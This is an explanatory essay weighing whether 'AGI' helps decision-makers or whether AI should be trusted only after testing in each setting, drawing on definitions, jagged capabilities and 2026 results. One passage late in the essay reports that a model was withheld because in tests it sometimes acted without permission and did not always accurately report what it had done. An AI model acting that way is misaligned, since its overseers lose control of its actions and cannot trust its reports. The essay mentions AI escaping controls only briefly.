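# Is AGI a useful concept for decisions, or should trust in AI be measured setting by setting?

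## What AGI means and which decisions depend on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of cognitive work. Companies name it as their goal, and governments and forecasters plan around its arrival, but they don't agree on which people a machine must match, at which work, or what counts as matching. Some critics think the concept misleads decision-makers and would replace it with measures of how far a given system can be trusted with a given kind of work. Defenders of the concept think it is still useful for purposes that such measures can't serve, above all planning years ahead.

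Suppose a hospital must decide whether to let an AI system send out chest X-ray reports without a radiologist checking them. The vendor tells the board that the system is AGI, and by some respectable definition it is. The board now knows that the system does well at most of a very wide range of mental work. It doesn't know whether that includes reading X-rays, how often the system misses a tumour, whether it copes with images from this hospital's old scanners, or what it does with an image too blurred to read. Knowing that the system is AGI does help the board decide how much access to give it, because a broadly able system could do a good deal besides reading X-rays if the hospital connected it to patient records and email. But most of what the board needs to know concerns the setting, meaning the kind of work, the users, tools and permissions, and the consequences of mistakes.

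### Where the term came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" began in long-range security planning, decades before anyone had a system to test. Its earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Gubrud (1997) warned of an arms race driven by such intelligence and by self-replicating factories. He meant systems, conscious or not, that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. He worried about a war machine that no longer depended on people, who get tired and sometimes refuse.

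The people who popularized the term hadn't read him. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". He emailed friends for other suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, date the coinage to 2001 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).) Goertzel told MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, that he dropped "Real AI" because narrow AI is real AI too. He disliked "strong AI" because it implied that everything else was "weak", which seemed an unfair description of a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase for a claim about machines having minds.

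The term AGI was meant to contrast with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small set of them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the term as an attempt to return the field to its original aim after years of work on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative used to separate researchers doing meaningful work from those wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work on games later helped advance machine intelligence. In both accounts, people used the term to say what researchers should work on as well as to describe a kind of machine.

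### Five definitions

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter. Google DeepMind's best-known proposal, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), compares nine earlier definitions and then proposes its own set of levels. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. He expected AI that can match humans at any task within five to ten years, according to a March 2025 CNBC report cited by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) rejects skill at tasks as the thing to measure. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, from the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, is the oldest of the five.

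| Whose definition | What AGI is | What it counts | Compared with whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Economic output | "Humans", not further specified |
| Morris and colleagues | At least median performance on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Performance on tasks | Adults who have the skill in question |
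| Hassabis | AI that can match humans at any task | The whole range of human abilities | Humans in general |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills across the range of human experience | Speed of learning, given what the system already had to go on | Human learners |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Systems with some self-understanding and self-control that solve varied problems and learn to solve unforeseen ones | Likeness to a mind, plus learning | Nobody |

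Definitions of AGI based on economic value and those based on capability can classify the same system differently. Morris and colleagues point out that an economic definition misses abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and seems to require that someone deploy the system. A machine able to do most paid work but kept out of it by law might never meet that definition, though Morris and colleagues would count it as AGI because they consider only what a system can do.

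"Levels of AGI" rates AI performance from "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (90th) and "Virtuoso" (99th) to "Superhuman". It places most academic definitions of AGI near Competent and OpenAI's nearer Virtuoso. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system that performs at the 80th percentile and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

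Chollet's disagreement with the others is more fundamental. In his phrase, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a known task with unlimited training data or enough built-in prior knowledge, so that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle an unknown task. Chess shows why people miss this. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have had the general ability to learn it and probably could have learned much else, but we can't infer the same about a chess program from its skill.

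OpenAI has become less specific about what AGI means. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by the company's chief executive, keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

### Generality and jaggedness

Nearly all the definitions rely on generality, which is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, not how well it does any one of them. A first-year student is more general than a pocket calculator, even though the calculator is superb at arithmetic and the student is mediocre at most things.

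Chollet separates several degrees of breadth. A system has local generalisation, or robustness, if it handles new examples of a familiar task, such as sorting photographs of cats and dogs it has never seen. It has broad generalisation, or flexibility, if it copes with situations its makers didn't foresee across a whole field of activity, such as driving anywhere. It has extreme generalisation if it handles new kinds of task that share only abstract features with anything it has met before, and Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the human range of this. Morris and colleagues use only two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality instead.

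Even five levels hide how uneven a system's abilities can be. A system can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at tasks that look similar, which is usually called jaggedness. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, gives the example that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". Different systems did those two things, but single systems are uneven as well. Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. Those particular gaps have changed a lot since then. People are uneven in familiar ways, so the hospital can guess a good deal about a doctor from an exam result, but Mitchell warns against making the same guess about a machine with the same score.

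### Word, concept and use

People arguing about AGI often fail to separate three questions that can have different answers: whether the word is clear, whether the concept refers to anything real, and whether it helps anyone decide what to do.

There is little dispute left that the term "AGI" is unclear. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the leading definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked five families of definition to see whether each supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance did. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, so this is more an illustration than a test, but the table above supports the same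 conclusion. Goertzel had already conceded in 2011 that "artificial", "general" and "intelligence" were each a poor fit.

Researchers disagree about whether the concept of AGI refers to anything real. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to an underlying general ability, the "g factor". Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, replies in Scientific American that such tests reflect what a culture currently values and teaches. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. Goertzel also holds that no real intelligence is totally general, but he thinks some are more general than others. A concept that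 comes in degrees is enough for many purposes, though less obviously enough for declaring that AGI has arrived.

Whether AGI is a clear concept, or refers to something real, doesn't settle whether it is useful. Harbour masters plan around "storm season" even though it has no exact start or end. A surgeon's blood group is clear and real, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whom to hire. Aguilera Briones borrows from philosophers the idea of conceptual engineering, which means asking what a concept would have to be like to do its job before asking what it "really" means. That order seems right, but it makes the usefulness of AGI depend on what the concept is used for.

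### The decisions at stake

The concept of AGI is used for at least six purposes. It sets research goals, as it did for Goertzel's circle and does in OpenAI's mission. It helps attract investment, and the AI Now Institute says the promise of imminent AGI is central to firms' pitches to investors. It appears in contracts, including the one between OpenAI and Microsoft. It also appears in regulation and government strategy. Mitchell notes that a change of definition could change how a policy applies, and the computer scientist Pei Wang thinks no rule can fit every definition. It influences decisions about deployment, such as the hospital's. Finally, it guides long-range preparation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a Millennium Project submission to the United Nations, Glenn complains that governments have drawn up principles and strategies for narrow AI but given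 little attention to the conditions under which AGI will first appear.

In some of these cases the term works as a decision trigger, a condition that, once met, obliges or permits someone to act. Under OpenAI's charter, for example, if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition, but someone would have to decide what counts as success.

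These uses have very different requirements. The hospital can test a particular system this month. A government planning for the 2030s has nothing to test yet and may have to rely on a rough idea of where the technology is going. A contract needs a condition that two parties with opposed interests, and perhaps a judge, will interpret the same way. A research goal can still inspire people even if it is too vague for a contract.

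### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on the system in a given setting. Either can exist without the other. Radiologists may approve a system's reports without careful checking because the prose is fluent, or refuse to use a system whose record is better than their own. Calling a system AGI is likely to raise people's trust in it immediately, but whether it should depends on the criteria in the definition.

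Ability and reliability are parts of trustworthiness that are easy to confuse. Ability is what a system can do, and one success may be enough to demonstrate it. Reliability is how consistently it gives acceptable results over repeated and varied trials. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can produce wildly different results when given the same task several times, especially if the task has many steps. Even a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will complete a twenty-step procedure without error only about 82 per cent of the time. Morris and colleagues partly account for reliability in their definition, since they don't consider a model's performance good enough if it can write code but isn't reliably correct. However, a percentile on "most tasks" doesn't give the error rate on a particular task.

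What people loosely call good intent is different from both skill and consistency. Burnell and colleagues use the word "propensities" for what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, such as how readily it takes risks or how far it acts in line with human values. An X-ray system could be skilled and consistent and still tend to issue a confident report where a careful doctor would ask for a second image. More skill wouldn't fix that habit, and a hospital would be just as worried about a temporary doctor who had it, however good their exam results.

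A domain-specific trust measure is a test or record that shows how far people can rely on a system in one setting, and under what supervision. For the X-ray system, it might be six months of reports checked against radiologists' own readings, with missed tumours counted separately from harmless errors. Burnell and colleagues, who aim to measure progress towards AGI, call such testing "absolutely critical" before deployment and say that their cognitive tests are no substitute for it. They expect the two to be used together, with the cognitive tests helping to explain why a system failed in a particular setting.

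## The case that AGI is too vague and too binary to guide decisions

A vague concept can still be useful, as storm season is to a harbour master. Critics of AGI as a concept argue that its vagueness matters now because AI has advanced far enough that whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition. People who once used the word for the same distant thing now mean different things by it, yet they still talk about AGI as a single event with a before and an after.

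### A fuzzy concept from far away and from inside

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this argument in 2026. She describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud of related definitions. Fuzzy concepts, such as justice, can be useful as long as listeners know roughly what the speaker means. Toner thinks AGI used to meet that condition. In the early 2000s, when all working AI systems were narrow, anyone who said "AGI" meant something much more capable and more general, and it didn't matter exactly what.

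Toner thinks the term AGI gave enough direction when AI was further from it, but is now too vague to be useful. In the same way, a driver leaving Hamburg can follow the instruction "head for the Alps" for most of a day, but in Innsbruck there are mountains on every side and the driver needs to know which one. The best AI systems now satisfy some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

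Toner blames AI's jagged progress. If AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have had to choose between them. With jagged progress, a system can meet one definition long before it meets another. Toner thinks the term "AGI" may have stopped being useful as early as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way that earlier systems weren't.

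She argues that three people can now believe they are discussing the same thing when one means o3 (an OpenAI model from 2025) with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. On 3 September 2026, for example, OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press conference by welcoming everyone to the age of AGI. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test on which Astra had just set a record, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Chief executives disagree too. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that AGI is already here and Sam Altman of OpenAI as calling it "not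 a super useful term".

Toner concedes that vagueness isn't always a fault. "AGI-pilled" is slang for someone who expects AI to become very good very soon and to matter enormously, and it works well partly because it doesn't commit anyone to details. She objects to vagueness when people have to reach a conclusion together, such as when AGI will arrive and what will happen then. In those conversations, she would have people name the particular change they expect, or say "superintelligence" if they mean something far beyond today's systems. The second suggestion may not stay useful, because Infobae reports that a presidential order of September 2026 requires US federal agencies to say "superintelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence", with the legal definition unchanged for now.

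### Where "everything" stops

Toner's argument leaves open whether someone could choose one definition from the cloud and make it precise. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist, doubts it in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), even though he has written a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*.

He begins with the naive idea of an AI that can do everything. If "everything" means every possible problem, the No Free Lunch theorem rules this out. It shows that all problem-solving methods, including blind guessing, do equally well on average across all possible problems, so no method can solve all of them within a fixed number of attempts.

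If "everything" means only the kind of thinking people are good at, it is still unclear which tasks count. Togelius asks whether they include falling in love, making a carbonara, planning a holiday or being a good friend, and he can't find a principle for deciding where the list ends. Definitions that use "most" have the same problem, because someone still has to draw up the list. Even for tasks that clearly belong on it, someone must decide how much training or prompting the system may have, how long it may take and how much it may cost.

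The most defensible definition of AGI that Togelius can offer is a system that does about 90 per cent of economically important non-physical tasks, with minimal instruction and at a speed, price and quality that compete with an average professional. He objects that technology keeps changing which tasks are economically important. Monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and people once made a living as typesetters. Taken literally, he says, the definition implies that civilisation has already reached AGI several times.

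Togelius considers two ways to settle which tasks count. The first is to use the tasks that were valuable in January 2025, but then AGI will mean something else next year. The second is to include every task that becomes valuable later, but nobody can test a system on tasks that nobody can predict. A carpenter in Roman Judea couldn't have known that people would one day need software engineers, or that humans could do the work.

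He gives up on the fixed list too quickly. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods from a particular year and replace the basket when spending habits change. A basket of 2025 tasks could work similarly. But the percentage of those tasks that AI can do would rise gradually, so the measure would be more useful to someone who wants to know how much work AI can do than to someone waiting for AGI to arrive.

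The complaint that AGI is too vague overlaps with the complaint that it is too binary. Togelius says the term implies that general intelligence is a single quantity and that reaching AGI is a distinct event, after which different rules apply. People are free to believe those things, but he thinks they should argue for them openly instead of assuming them by using the term. Evans gives an example of the same mistake in *Ways to think about AGI*. Someone who defines AGI as equal to people in every way, then presumes that more computing power would make it far more intelligent and that it could escape any controls, has already assumed the conclusion that it is dangerous.

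### What a declaration of AGI would change

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI and a company announced that its new model met it, it wouldn't be obvious what a hospital or a government should do differently. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that the announcement would give neither a reason to act differently. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre with which both are affiliated, summarises them as saying that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold.

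Narayanan and Kapoor think that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, will be neither obvious when it comes nor important at once. Nobody could doubt whether the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, because the bomb either exploded or it didn't, and the effects on the war and on world politics followed quickly. Many people expect the same of AGI.

Their main reason is that economic effects depend on adoption. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity, computers and the internet did, because firms have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and societies have to work out laws and norms. Announcing that a model is AGI doesn't speed up any of this. For example, a much better X-ray model doesn't help patients until the hospital has connected it to its scanners, changed how radiologists work and settled who is responsible for a missed tumour.

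Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the surrounding world. Unlike capability, which is a property of the system itself, power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. They say discussions of AGI risk conflate the two. In their view, people can keep AI under human oversight at any level of capability, and businesses will have good commercial reasons to do so. The claim about businesses is more a forecast than a finding, and their essay refers readers to a longer paper for replies to obvious objections, such as competition between companies and deception by the AI.

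They also think a better definition wouldn't help. Nobody can check a definition based on effects, such as OpenAI's, by examining the AI alone, because the effects also depend on what people let the AI do. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because nobody can observe those workings well. That leaves definitions based on behaviour, which in practice means scores on tests, and developers can train a system to pass a test without making it useful. People can therefore learn little about a system's effects from a definition they can check on the day of release, and they can't apply a definition based on effects until the system has been adopted.

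Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a government "Manhattan Project for AGI" because nobody would know when it had succeeded or how much more money it needed. They also see little value in using export controls to delay China by a few months if the benefits of AI take decades to arrive. They want governments to help industries adopt AI productively and safely, and businesses to experiment carefully before automating anything important.

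The essay's subtitle denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, which seems too strong. Slow adoption limits AI's effect on the economy as a whole, but a single attacker can break into computers without waiting for the economy to reorganise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety policy. Experts found that Astra, without its usual safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing in well-defended browsers. OpenAI therefore launched a version that refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. The company acted on a threshold for one dangerous ability, not for AGI, which supports the narrower claim that AGI is the wrong threshold to watch.

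Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception. They concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and that it might bring some sudden effects. They want early warning systems for it, but argue that no definition of AGI would provide the warning, since AGI could exist without recursive self-improvement and recursive self-improvement could happen without AGI. How much this exception matters depends on how likely a sudden jump is. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It argues that planning for a single decisive deployment, or for one party gaining a decisive advantage, is important only to the extent that a large jump is likely.

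In a 2025 column in the *Taipei Times*, Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, would replace the debate about AGI with the question "What does it actually do?" He accepts that predictions of major disruption deserve attention and that the word AGI attracts it. But he thinks business leaders and policymakers would learn more by asking what different types of AI can and can't do. He mainly argues that a job is more than a collection of tasks. A mathematician, for example, does more than solve problems. Workers also weigh conflicting priorities, abandon failing plans and deal with other people, and no test with right and wrong answers measures much of that. He notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, but that the United States had a shortage of radiologists when the column appeared.

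Some of Lichfield's evidence is out of date. He wrote that models which did well on other tests could barely score at all on some newer ones with ambiguous rules, but OpenAI now reports 95 per cent for Astra on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The question is still a good one, partly because the answer can change every few months without anyone having to decide whether AGI has arrived, but there has to be a system to ask it about.

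### Uneven abilities in 2026

Most of these arguments rely on jaggedness, and critics in 2025 were describing much weaker systems. If the newest models had become equally good at everything, the definitions in Toner's cloud would be converging. The evidence suggests that the models are still uneven, though it needs careful interpretation.

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems written and checked by experts. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the most difficult set, has had 43 problems since June 2026, when Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns the solution. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 97.6 per cent, which corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 problems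 that Epoch keeps private. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but the score is extraordinary even if that helped a little.

Research is a different kind of work because nobody supplies a well-posed question with a checkable answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work, using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original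 authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one fault in the surrounding software that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven team collaborators who answered beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

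The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. One had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. The other tried a few possible signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called a huge leap. Both agents also had access to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same problems as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have rethought the research.

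These two results come from different models, so they don't show that a single system is brilliant at mathematics and poor at research. Astra came out after the study and might have done better. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 in OpenAI's results, so the gap between mathematics and research is still large in this fairer comparison.

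The research study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading and had already answered the same question in their own way. Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the study, so people arguing against AGI as a concept helped produce some of the best evidence for their own case. They published what material they could so that other experts can judge the work, and the quoted criticisms are specific enough that bias alone seems unlikely to explain two clear rejections. It is much less certain whether the result will hold for the next generation of models.

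The choice of benchmark tasks may help explain why mathematics scores and research results differ so much. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, which can make a system look more capable than it is in use. Benchmarks can also make a system look less capable, since they tend to allow small budgets and little time. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that people who declare AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

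Astra's results are uneven even within mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each problem, and required proofs that a computer can verify. Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. This shows that a near-perfect score on one set of hard problems is a poor guide to the next set, but it hardly shows that Astra is worse than human mathematicians, since no human had solved any of the 68 when the test was created. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and without a human score on AutomationBench, nobody can say whether Astra does worse than people, or by how much.

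### When vagueness does harm

Jaggedness alone isn't enough to establish the critics' conclusion. The word AGI misleads decision-makers only if systems meet its different definitions years apart and those milestones call for different actions. If a system were going to meet every definition within three months, a ministry could plan for "AGI" without choosing one. The ministry also wouldn't need to choose if systems met the definitions ten years apart but it would respond the same way each time, such as by hiring people who can test AI systems.

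On the first condition, Toner's evidence is that serious people have been saying since April 2025 that AGI is here, while others say it is a decade or more away. But people who share a definition can still disagree about dates because they expect different rates of progress. Lichfield's list of what AI leaders meant by AGI in 2025 shows disagreement about both definitions and rates of progress. Yann LeCun meant AI that operates in the physical world and thought it was at least five to ten years away. Elon Musk meant AI smarter than the smartest human, which is no easier a standard, and expected it within a couple of years.

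The gap between meeting an easy definition of AGI and meeting a demanding one is already well over a year. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI when it was released in April 2025. Almost eighteen months later, AI that people can safely leave to work alone doesn't seem to have arrived. Infobae reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done.

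The first condition looks true so far, but nobody knows how much longer it will hold. In OpenAI's results, Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1 per cent. If other weak areas improve as fast, AI could meet the remaining definitions of AGI within a fairly short time of each other.

The second condition is easier to defend. Infobae distinguishes two kinds of AI that are both called AGI: AI that does well-defined tasks under supervision, and AI that people could leave to work alone. If the hospital's vendor means the first, a radiologist should keep checking every report, but if it means the second, and the claim is true, the radiologist may be able to stop. The same claim could therefore lead the board to opposite decisions. Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because AI that can do most office work calls for help for displaced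 workers, while AI that can improve itself calls for controls on the laboratories building it, and either could come first.

Some decisions don't meet the second condition. For example, whichever current definition of AGI a university uses, it should teach its students how AI systems fail. The vagueness that critics object to is harmless for decisions like this.

Even a binary concept can work well if people know where the line is and the line tracks something they care about. For example, the law treats the eighteenth birthday as the start of adulthood, although people mature gradually, because everyone can check the date and age is a rough guide to maturity. AGI currently meets neither condition. People use the term as though it had a sharp threshold, but they disagree about where that threshold is.

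A defender might reply that people can say "AGI" and then specify what they mean, as many careful writers do. Togelius suggests a useful test, which is to replace the word with a more precise term every time it appears in an argument and see whether the argument changes. He expects it often will, usually by becoming narrower. Suppose a minister reads that AGI will arrive by 2030 and cause mass unemployment. If the minister replaces "AGI" with "AI that scores above most professionals on written tests", mass unemployment probably no longer follows. With "AI that employers can hire in place of most office workers", it follows much more easily, but the 2030 date then needs its own evidence.

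## The case that AGI is an empty idea that distorts priorities

Some critics think AGI would be a bad goal however anyone defined it. On their view, a minister who replaces "AGI" with a more exact term may still be planning around the wrong thing. They tend to claim both that a machine couldn't have "general intelligence" and that pursuing it diverts money and attention from better goals. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people can waste money on something real, and a confused idea can lead to useful work, as when an alchemist discovered phosphorus while trying to make gold.

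### Six traps for researchers

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. The sixteen researchers who wrote it work at universities, non-profits and companies, including Google. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for a research community to choose its goals well. They say that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, but not that AGI created the traps.

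Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the illusion of consensus, in which people share a word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Salvaggio, a co-author writing for himself, gives an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). In a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, the meaning of AGI shifted from AI that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and then to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio says would include calculators. Toner similarly complains about a fuzzy cloud of definitions, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues aren't asking for agreement. They object to people ignoring the dispute. People also dispute what privacy and fairness mean, and the paper treats those disputes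 as healthy because they bring out differences in values.

A vague goal can also lead to bad science, because researchers who haven't said what would count as progress can find it in almost any result. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a claim that a model showed "imagination" because it could link objects to their wider visual context. Nobody had established that this ability is what people mean by imagination. Salvaggio compares such claims to saying that a bridge understands gravity because it bears weight, when bearing weight shows only that the bridge was engineered well.

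Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a goal as purely technical even though it depends on what people value. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 without examining the values behind it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think intelligence is like health, in that defining it means deciding which abilities are desirable. Someone who ranks a system that proves theorems above one that calms frightened patients is making such a decision, even if they don't notice.

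In a goal lottery, a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives, not merit. For instance, researchers chase record scores on benchmarks because records bring money and reputation, even when the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of Chollet's ARC tests, which he meant to encourage new approaches, because press attention has made them another benchmark on which researchers compete for top scores.

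The paper coins the term "generality debt" for postponing a hard decision in the hope that a general system will take care of it. One example comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, he dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people are badly organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. The institute replies that a solution would still need political will, cooperation between countries and money to rehouse people, and that AGI would supply none of these. Schmidt might be right, but he would need to show that AGI is likely to arrive in time and that intelligence can remove the remaining obstacles.

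The last trap, normalized exclusion, is the habit of leaving people out when setting goals. Salvaggio points out that labour unions have had little say in AGI, although almost everyone expects it to transform work. Cost excludes people too. Even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies, so the companies largely decide what the field works on.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues illustrate these traps well, but they don't measure how much the idea of AGI adds to them. Some of their examples involve narrow AI, such as image-recognition software that labeled Black people as gorillas, and researchers also chased benchmark records on narrow tasks. The argument is most convincing for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, which depend on the idea of a general system. For example, expecting a general system could lead people to put off climate policy in a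 way that expecting a better chess program would not.

### Many specific goals or one general one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals very specifically. They also recommend that the field pursue many goals at once and spread its computing power more evenly among them. They want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines, the people AI affects and the workers who label its training data.

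"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" considers the objection that a better definition of AGI would remove the traps it describes. It concedes that Morris and colleagues largely avoid the illusion of consensus, and that other attempts might succeed too. But it argues that people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. It also argues that "intelligence" and "general" arouse such strong hopes and fears that no definition will stop people from projecting a utopia or a catastrophe onto them. If the field must have one overarching aim, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings.

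That aim is vaguer than any current definition of AGI, so vagueness can't be their main objection. They could answer that people have established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of particular patients or customers. That is true, but someone must first choose them and decide which of their needs matter, and a lab that aims at AGI can make its large goal concrete in the same way.

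Vague goals have been productive before. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a critical history of that older term, the linguist Bender (2026) says it was marketing from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label for the grant proposal for their 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, which covered topics as different as programming languages and artificial neurons. Bender objects that people still use the term to lump together unrelated technologies, such as machine translation, automatic transcription and the prediction of protein shapes. Yet these technologies are impressive, and the lack of an agreed definition of AI clearly didn't stop engineers from building them. That doesn't prove that the label helped, since engineers might have built translation software under any name.

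The term AGI has produced specific proposals too. In 2023, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* surveyed 92 experts on 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that the labs should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. They could agree without first settling what AGI is, probably because the companies were easy to identify. Each of these measures also makes sense for a company that has never mentioned AGI.

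Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, takes the concept of AGI seriously but doubts that it is the right goal for now. He thinks AGI could change the world, and he put his name to an attempt to define it by comparison with a well-educated adult. He rejects definitions based on profit, since iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI. In the near term, he wants companies to concentrate on specialised tools for problems in science, medicine and education, with the self-driving-car company Waymo and some of Google DeepMind's work as models.

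His evidence is weaker than his advice. He cites a study from MIT's NANDA Initiative in which 95 per cent of companies that ran AI pilot projects saw little or no return. But the study had no comparison group of companies using specialised tools, so we can't tell whether those would have done better. General models have also improved a great deal since he wrote in 2025. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, did very well on FrontierMath.

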